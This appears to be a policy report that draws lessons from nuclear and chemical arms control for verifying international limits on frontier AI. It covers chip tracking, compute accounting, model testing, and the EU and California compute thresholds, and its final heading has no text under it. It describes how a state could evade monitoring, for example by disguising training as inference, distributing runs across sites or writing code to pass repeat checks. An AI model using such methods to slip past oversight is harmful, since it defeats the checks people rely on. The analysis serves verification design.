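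To make material for a bomb, Iraq tried several methods of uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the type of uranium that a weapon needs. One was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then given up for more efficient methods. Before the Gulf War, at least one government suspected that Iraq had an enrichment site. Before the first post-war inspection team left Vienna, officials told it to look there for enrichment by a more modern method. The site was indeed for enrichment, but by electromagnetic separation.

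Iraq got around safeguards without any new invention. Safeguards worked best against a state that took material from its civilian stocks, where inspectors would notice the loss, but Iraq built a separate supply using a method from the 1940s that other countries had abandoned. Forecasts of new nuclear technology would not have warned anyone about this method. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that enrichment had become cheaper and more accessible since 1970, so technical progress did play a part. But the IAEA also needed to consider every way a state could obtain material, including ways that looked obsolete.

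The IAEA had made limited use of the powers it already had. Its agreements gave it the right and the duty to safeguard all peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, and it could request a special inspection outside the usual locations. Officials had come to see such requests as confrontational and thought they needed a compelling case to make one. In the year before the war, some governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases, but they gave the IAEA no evidence it could use to find a site. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the purchases may not have pointed to any particular place.

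### From the discovery to the Additional Protocol

The IAEA began with changes it could make under existing agreements. In November 1991 it sent a first proposal to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, though it expected them to be rare. It also called on states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

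North Korea soon tested these powers. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples showed that it had done so several times. American satellite images also revealed two buildings that looked like disguised waste stores. The IAEA formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused, even after the Board demanded that it comply. The IAEA's existing authority was enough to detect the false declaration, partly because the suspect buildings were close to declared ones, but not to get inspectors inside.

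Wider changes required new legal authority and took much longer. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) gives the timetable. In December 1993 the agency started a programme to study the cost, legality and technical value of possible measures. In June 1995 it separated the measures it could introduce at once from those that needed states' consent. A drafting committee open to all members met from July 1996 to April 1997, and 61 states took part. The Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. The formal negotiation took only nine months, which Rosenthal and colleagues attribute to the five years of preparation before it.

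A state that adopts the protocol must tell the IAEA about many activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a declared nuclear site and ask to go elsewhere to resolve a question. They can also take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

*Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes how analysts use the extra information to compare the equipment one state says it has exported with what the receiving state reports, and to look for trade that neither has mentioned. If something does not match, the IAEA can ask for an explanation and then for access. An exporter's report can also reveal something about a buyer that has not adopted the protocol. Iraq's imports of specialised equipment would have been much harder to hide under these rules.

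The IAEA had to give up some of what it wanted. It initially proposed checking that exported equipment had reached its declared destination, but governments objected to the cost and doubted that such checks would work. A US proposal that states report equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses also failed. Germany, which worried about its nuclear industry, resisted parts of the plan. Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues cite, wrote that it took a personal call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change the German position. Rosenthal and colleagues consider American leadership essential to the outcome. The US Department of Energy paid for their history, but Meier's account also supports that conclusion.

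Each state decides for itself whether to adopt the protocol, so no single government could veto it for the others, but a government with something to hide can decline to join. Australia was the first to sign, on 23 September 1997, according to a note accompanying the IAEA's *Draft Model Protocol to Strengthen and Improve the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1997). By March 2009, 90 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had concluded protocols, but Iran, Egypt, Brazil and three other states with more than one nuclear facility had not. In May 2017, 129 countries had a protocol in force, according to *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017).

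### A simple procedure that nobody has used

The Additional Protocol has two annexes that go out of date quickly. One lists manufacturing activities that states must declare, and the other lists equipment whose export they must report. The negotiators knew that both would need updating. Some governments wanted every state, or the IAEA's full membership, to approve each change, but others feared this would be too slow. The negotiators settled on a simpler process, in which the IAEA's Board can amend either list on the advice of a group of experts that any member state can join. A change takes effect for every state with a protocol four months after the Board adopts it.

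By 2023 no government had formally proposed a change, according to Goodman and Stern. The negotiators had taken the equipment list from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that maintains its own list for export controls and has amended it 13 times since then.

The annexes to the Model Additional Protocol have become outdated. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) describes a study of 38 technologies that the lists did not cover. Some existing entries also need revision. The entry for reactor coolant pumps cites an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so exporters may report too many pumps or too few. An update could also shorten the lists. Nuclear-grade graphite, for example, is now so widely available that reports on it may be of little use to the IAEA.

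Mayhew attributes the lack of action mainly to politics. The Board must first set up the expert group, and he expects the effort to fail if governments treat it as a political contest. An earlier committee on strengthening safeguards, active from 2005 to 2007, had that problem. The equipment list has been sensitive from the start. In 1992 Mexico objected that using the suppliers' list would be "tantamount to endorsing the guidelines of a small group of countries". Mayhew also worries that the longer the clause goes unused, the more political its first use will seem, so he recommends regular reviews.

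A quick procedure saves time only after somebody proposes a change. The suppliers can revise their list among themselves, but a proposal at the IAEA could reopen an argument between exporting and importing countries about who decides what is sensitive.

### Three delays compared

The table lists four dates for each of three gaps. For MIRVs, the agreed change is SALT II, which counted missiles by type but never entered into force. The final date is when START began to limit warheads.

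| Case | Step | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRV counting | First warning: McNamara tells President Johnson of the danger | January 1968 | Kieninger |
| | Trigger: first Soviet missiles with MIRVs enter service | 1974 | Norris and colleagues |
| | Agreed change: SALT II | 1979 | Mayhew and colleagues |
| | Entry into force: START | 1994 | Mayhew and colleagues |
| Novichok listing | First disclosure: Mirzayanov's newspaper article | 1992 | Arab News |
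| | Trigger: Salisbury attack | March 2018 | Costanzi and Koblentz |
| | Agreed change: members extend Schedule 1 by consensus | November 2019 | Costanzi and Koblentz |
| | Entry into force | June 2020 | Arms Control Today |
| Additional Protocol | First disclosure: inspectors find Iraq's programme | 1991 | Rosenthal and colleagues |
| | Trigger: the same discovery | 1991 | Rosenthal and colleagues |
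| | Agreed change: Board approves the model text | May 1997 | IAEA |
| | Entry into force: separately in each state, 129 by this date | May 2017 | Kovacic and colleagues |

Most of the delay in adding Novichok agents to the schedules came before the amendment procedure began. About 26 years passed between the first disclosure of the agents and the Salisbury attack, and the procedure then took 27 months. Members could not have amended the schedules before the Convention took effect in 1997, but even from then the wait was about 21 years. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments did not raise the agents during the original negotiations because they did not want to expose their intelligence sources and feared that publicity would help other countries make the agents. A faster amendment procedure would not have removed either concern.

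With MIRVs, negotiating limits and bringing them into force took longer than the wait between McNamara's warning and the first Soviet deployment. The wait lasted six years, and no treaty limiting warheads was in force until 20 years after the deployment. For some of those 20 years, both governments said they would observe SALT II, though they had not ratified it. Counting only to the signing of SALT II, the process took five years, slightly less than the wait. The comparison also depends on counting from the Soviet deployment, since talks on SALT II had already begun in 1972.

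Work on the Additional Protocol began without delay because the disclosure of Iraq's nuclear programme prompted it. Agreement took about six years, and twenty years after that some states had still not adopted it. The gap in the rules had existed long before it was discovered. Negotiators had accepted limited access for inspectors in 1971, and by 1987 Iraq's programme had been running long enough to have abandoned one enrichment method.

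Three cases are too few to establish an average delay, and these three are well known because their gaps caused trouble. Changes that went smoothly attract less attention. For example, the IAEA's Board agreed to ask for earlier notice of new nuclear plants about three months after receiving the first proposal.

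## What AI verification proposals would measure

AI agreements have no comparable record of updates because researchers are still working out how to check compliance with one. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A developer trains such a model by running thousands of specialised chips for months to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question, is called inference.

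Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to a limit on large training runs. Inspectors would locate the AI chips, set aside those that could not support a large run, and check what the rest were doing. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars on evasion, so they sought methods that would make a prohibited run far slower, ideally by a factor of more than 100. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, combine many of the same methods into one system.

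| Method | Unit of account | Observable signal | Assumption linking it to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating and counting chips | AI chip | Serial numbers, factory records, replies to location signals | A dangerous model needs many specialised chips |
| Monitoring data centres | Data centre | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply | Those chips sit together in a few large places |
| Inspecting sites | Declared site | What inspectors and cameras see | Dangerous work happens at declared sites |
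| Recording workloads | Chip-hour | Logs, and repeat runs of a sample | More training compute makes a more dangerous model |
| Classifying workloads | Training run | Power use and traffic between chips | Training looks different from permitted work |
| Testing models | Model | Test results | The tests reveal dangerous abilities, and the tested model is the one in use |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret project | Staff reports, intercepted messages, missing experts | A violation needs many people who know about it |

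### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves and track it to its destination. Owners would also have to register the millions of chips already in use, which nobody had tracked centrally.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner had secretly removed 5 percent of the chips, checking 60 serial numbers chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

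Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. Nvidia's H100 chip already contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government with physical access to them.

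Any count of AI chips depends on how they are defined, and the proposed definition comes from American export controls, which classify chips by their performance and how they are marketed. A new type of chip that trained models well but fell outside the definition would not be counted until the parties amended the definition. As with Novichok agents, the agreement might still prohibit a large training run on these chips, but routine inspections would miss it.

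### Data centres and inspections

Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, much as they photographed missile silos, but a photograph is unlikely to show whether the building will hold AI chips or ordinary computers. It may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, except perhaps by its cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart thought a search for hidden data centres might work if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips.

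Smaller sites matter more as distributed training improves. This method trains one model on chips in separate places, linked by a network, so several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could do the work of one large data centre. Developers currently prefer a few large sites, but a government hiding a prohibited run would have good reason to spread it out. Satellite images would then show no large data centre, just as they show no silo when a country puts its missiles on vehicles.

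Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips, install cameras and watch the gates for chips going in or out. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted continuous monitoring of this kind at missile factories. But inspectors at a declared site learn little about an undeclared one, as they found in Iraq. A limit on training would apply to a secret data centre from the first day, but nobody would routinely inspect the site.

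### Accounting for chip-hours

Inspectors who know where the chips are must also find out what the chips are being used for. One method, compute accounting, measures use in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The operator logs every job and then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If a prohibited training run would take 5 million, then to rule one out the operator has to show that more than 16.6 million, or about 77 percent, went to permitted work.

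The inspectors would check the log by repeating parts of some jobs in a data centre that both governments trusted and comparing the results. In principle, the trusted data centre could report only whether the results matched, so the other government would never see the code. But somebody would have to build it, and the operator would have to send it code that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues add that a cheater could design code to pass a partial repeat. Even an honest repeat can give slightly different results, because a model does not always produce exactly the same output from the same input.

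Distributed training also makes the accounting harder. If five data centres of this size each left 5 percent of their chip-hours unverified, the total would be 5.4 million chip-hours, enough for the prohibited run.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chip-hours a given capability requires. If the run took only 2.5 million, each operator would have to account for more than 88 percent of its chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart warn that algorithmic progress will probably allow dangerous training runs with less and less compute. They also expect substantial danger from inference and from post-training (further training that improves an existing model). AI systems that carried out AI research could speed up these changes, so a limit might become ineffective before the parties could revise it.

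This resembles the effect of simulation on the test ban, because developers might no longer need the large run that the agreement forbids. Accurate logs would not help, since every operator could be complying. Scher and Thiergart chose a limit on training runs partly because it is easier to define than dangerous AI development. They did not claim that it is the best rule, and they doubted that the size of a run would remain a good enough guide to danger.

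### Checking the work from outside

Inspectors might be able to recognise training without reading any code, by measuring how much power the chips use and how much data passes between them. But Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government might make training look like inference by accepting a 20 percent slowdown, which it could easily tolerate. Inspectors would then lose the signal, much as American analysts lost information when the Soviet Union encrypted its telemetry.

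An inspector could make this harder by reviewing the code once while recording the power use of a permitted job. Later, the inspector would check only that the power use still matched the recording.

Another approach is to limit the connections between chips. Chips training a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights, and a full set of corrections contains one number for every weight, which is far more data than a written answer. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

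Scher and Thiergart considered this limit on connection speed one of the most effective options if governments needed verification soon, because it requires only networking equipment, cameras and inspections. It would obstruct some legitimate work, such as generating video. It also assumes that large training runs need fast connections. Developers are trying to train models with less communication, and if they succeed, the limit will no longer prevent large training runs.

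A more adaptable design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory, count operations or block connections to other chips. An international authority could change the processor's instructions remotely, so inspectors would not need new hardware whenever training methods changed. They would still need to know which new methods were dangerous, and each government would have to be sure that the other had not built in a secret way around the controls.

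### Testing models

Testing a finished model measures what it can do rather than the resources used to build it. Evaluators might, for example, assess how much the model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

Evaluators would need to know that they were testing the right model. A protected area on a chip, called a trusted execution environment, can run only code that both parties have approved, without revealing the model's weights to the evaluators or the test questions to the developer. The parties could also use it to confirm that the tested weights matched the ones in use. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature.

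The results of AI evaluations are harder to interpret than those of traditional arms inspections. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that traditional verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. AI evaluators have no comparable instrument for detecting harm before it happens. Research into models' internal workings might eventually provide one, but its results are not yet conclusive enough for experts to agree on.

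A model that fails to do something dangerous in a test might still succeed with better instructions or additional tools. Tests also cover only the dangers their designers thought of. A model with an unexpected dangerous ability could pass them all, and a rule based on these tests would not cover that ability, just as the limit on launchers did not cover MIRVs.

### People who know

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, and both have precedents. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or recruit sources without the other government's permission. Scher and Thiergart note that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips. Monitors could check whether any of them had disappeared into a secret project.

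These methods depend heavily on how many people a violation involves. Suppose each participant independently has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 1,000 people would then have a 63 percent chance of being exposed within the year, while one with 50 people would have a 5 percent chance. If frontier work came to need smaller teams, these methods would become less effective too.

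A report is also useful only if governments act on it, and Mirzayanov's disclosure of the Novichok programme shows how long that can take.

### Six layers with a common limit

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use external devices. Network taps copy the data passing between chips, and sensors measure things such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, once complete, is meant to verify compliance without the others.

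Six layers of verification could catch far more violations than one. If the layers were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape all six only once in 64 attempts on average. Real layers would share some weaknesses. For example, a government able to silence whistleblowers could also coach its employees before interviews.

Extra layers help much less when the rule is out of date. The system is designed to detect "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. If a developer could make a dangerous model with far less, all six layers could work perfectly and find no violation. Baker and colleagues accept that even a small deployment of a frontier model might be dangerous, and they think built-in chip features and network taps might detect one. Power sensors probably would not, because a small deployment could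 fall within their margin of error, and interviews might fail because so few people would be involved. The paper also leaves open which technical rules would reduce the danger.

### What exists and what does not

The table groups the methods by how ready they were when the two papers appeared. Some of the hardware may have advanced since then.

| Stage in 2024–25 | Methods | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
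| Usable | Chip registers, inspections, cameras, satellites, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Governments have to grant access or protect informants |
| Partly built or in prototype | Secret keys in chips, trusted execution environments, repeat runs of training | Nobody has shown that they can withstand a well-funded state |
| Design only | Jointly trusted data centres, FlexHEG processors, jointly vetted network taps, chips that can run models but not train them | Engineers have to build and test them |

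Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that governments could set up a chip register and begin counting chips on site within a year. They allowed two years for joint monitoring of data centre exits and two to four for location signals. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG processor in under two years, but that producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take about another year. Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get around the chip features and external devices until both had improved substantially.

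The verification methods that are ready mostly show where chips are and who works on them, while methods that would show what the chips are doing still need development. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is plausible, but governments would have to grant the kind of access they have historically been most reluctant to give.

### The Uppsala proposals

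In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden held a research event on what arms control could teach AI governance. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation about 47 percent of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

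One proposal would create a new organisation to run a permanent monitoring network. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and others when something looked unusual. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. That would address a weakness of relying on governments to make accusations, shown by the lack of a challenge inspection after the 2020 Navalny poisoning.

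But an automatic trigger needs a reliable signal. Electricity use can rise for innocent reasons, and a distributed training run might not produce an obvious rise anywhere. The proposal leaves calibrating the triggers to future work. Staffing would also be difficult. The proposal estimates that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

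Novichok agents and epibatidine make it hard to accept Andersson Sundén and colleagues' argument that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 "largely hold" because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. The researchers are more convincing when they say that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Even 24 months is shorter than the time between the Salisbury attack and the Novichok listings coming into force.

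*Trust but Quantify*, a second project from the event, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively the parties could check compliance. START scored highest, at about 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. The researchers chose the weight of each feature, and the score does not measure whether inspectors were looking at the right thing. They concluded that reporting duties and inspections with agreed triggers would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems or training data. But compute accounting depends on access to code, so the checks governments would accept most readily may reveal the least about what the chips are doing.

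### What is in force in late 2026

No binding international limit on frontier AI development appears to be in force. The Uppsala researchers still treated an AI treaty as hypothetical in April 2026, and the arrangements announced since then do not limit chips, training compute or capabilities.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*; CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*).

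Even the incident channel needs further work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thinks one likely example is an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) breaking into websites in the other country. In Harris's terms, the channel would provide warning rather than verification, because there is no limit to verify.

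Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Outsiders would find compliance very difficult to check, since satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a computer made a decision. Trump also said he and Xi would create joint safety mechanisms, TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports.

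The United States and China are competing over the chips that inspectors would need to count. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Export controls can make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer places. But Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it built its own industry. That industry would give inspectors a separate supply chain to follow. The dispute remained unresolved after the summit, and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

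On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that their controls work, appoint a board committee for oversight, and let an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls. In June, Trump had already ordered a voluntary system of government review before models are released, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

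The commitment to outside evaluators is the part of the accord closest to verification. But the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Two companies could pass their audits after very different tests. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

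## AI compute rules that technology has already strained

No international agreement limits AI development, but governments already have rules based on the quantities that most verification proposals would measure. The European Union and California each place extra duties on models whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The United States restricts exports of chips above a performance limit.

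These rules are domestic laws and export controls, not arms control treaties. They should be easier to keep current than a treaty because a government can change them without a rival's consent and can demand records from the companies it regulates. Even so, all three have had trouble keeping up with the technology.

### What the EU and California count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, as the law stood on 27 July 2026). The Act classifies such a model as having "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

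The law allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than its compute would indicate. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Providers can estimate training compute in two ways, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe. For many language models, a good approximation is

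C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, meaning the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days and 10^26 in just under eight months.

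California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, shows that a developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

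Both governments had to decide which computing counts as training.

| Computing | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data with another model | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not mentioned |
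| Training the larger model that a smaller one learns from | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Research experiments that only teach the developers something | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Running the model for users | Not counted | Not mentioned |

The EU column comes from an annex in which the European Commission (2025) admits that a complete list is not feasible because training methods change too quickly. The annex allows estimates to be off by 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used slightly more than 10^25. This error is small compared with those that follow.

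### Who can change the number

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act. Article 51 requires it to do so when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary to reflect the state of the art.

In California, only the Legislature can change the compute threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Lawmakers had considered quicker procedures. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state body set the threshold from 2027, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A statement in a legislative analysis of SB 53 describes a version that let the Attorney General adjust the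 bill's scope, but the final law left that power out.

Europe has the quicker procedure but has been slow to use it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not yet committed to changing it, although tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July, days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

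### Better algorithms

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year from how well language models predicted text. A later estimate is about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Scher's 2025 estimate of 16 to 60 times is for catch-up progress, which is how much less compute later developers need to match a capability that a leading model already has. Later developers can copy published methods and learn from existing models, so catch-up progress should be faster than progress at the frontier. It is also the more relevant figure for a rule meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

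Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how much it would need later if efficiency improved at a constant rate.

| Improvement per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

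If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model with this capability would still be just above the EU threshold after two years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the model would need less than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough guide for whether a model is general-purpose. The uncertainty in the middle estimate is larger than the gap between the rows. Its range puts the requirement after two years anywhere from 10^26 FLOP, the same as today, down to 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

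These rows are not forecasts, because a rate measured over a few years may not last, and an improvement that helps a model write code may do little for chemistry. But a government setting a compute threshold today cannot tell whether it will be out of date in seven months or in several years.

Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. *The Closing Window* points out that a dangerous model might eventually need so little compute that someone could train it on a small cluster nobody monitors. It argues that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

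### More computing at the time of use

A developer can also make a finished model more capable, without using any more training compute, by letting it reason longer about each question or try many answers and keep the best. For example, if a model solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then 50 independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution more than 99 percent of the time. Repeated attempts work much better for computer code, which a program can test, than for questions with no quick way to check the answer.

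Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU threshold, a similar US reporting rule (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary approach all ignore the compute a model uses when it runs. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one model might need only 10^24 in another that uses more compute on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they held for even some dangerous capabilities, a model trained with a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's rules could have those capabilities. Tools and memory can also add abilities after training.

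One response is to count the computing done when a model is used, as well as the computing done to train it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends a measure that includes both, since developers can trade one for the other. But training compute is fixed once a model is finished, while computing at the time of use depends on what each customer does with it. One user might use a thousand times more computing on a question than another, so the developer could not know before release whether the model would exceed the limit.

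Regulators could instead make cloud companies check who their customers are and keep records of what those customers run. Monitoring training this way means watching a fairly small number of customers who rent many chips for weeks. Ansari notes that monitoring use means sorting through huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, and that reading them raises privacy problems. He assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15. He rated none as adequate against a capable state that runs the system itself, the case an international agreement would have to deal with.

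### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns much of what the larger one can do without repeating all of the larger model's training. The Commission's guidelines count the compute needed to generate private training data but exclude the compute used to train the larger model.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's approximation, well above the threshold. The company then uses the model to write 1 trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about a third as much computing per token as training, so this adds 10^24 FLOP. Finally, the company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the new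 ones, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's official total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, even though making it this way required the larger model.

The smaller model would usually be less capable than its parent, which would itself be subject to the rules. The exclusion also makes sense because counting the parent's training in full would put every small model distilled from a large one over the threshold, including harmless ones. A developer using another company's model might also have no way of knowing how much compute went into it.

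Adapting an existing model takes even less compute. Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a narrower set of data, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning therefore falls far below that threshold, however it changes the model's behaviour. The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many businesses that make minor changes.

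### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. A regulator ranking GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 first, although GPT-5 outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

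Epoch AI attributes this to changes in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute on the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, than on post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI suggests, using illustrative figures, that a developer who had spent $200 million on the initial stage and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on the initial stage and $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total by about nine-tenths. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare while competing with other companies.

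Epoch AI made this finding without published figures from OpenAI, and it counted only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. Epoch AI did not claim that GPT-5 fell below either legal threshold. It also expected training compute to start growing again, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the total. The old trend may only have paused, but a pause of a year or two is long enough to mislead a regulator who relies on that trend.

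### What the thresholds are still good for

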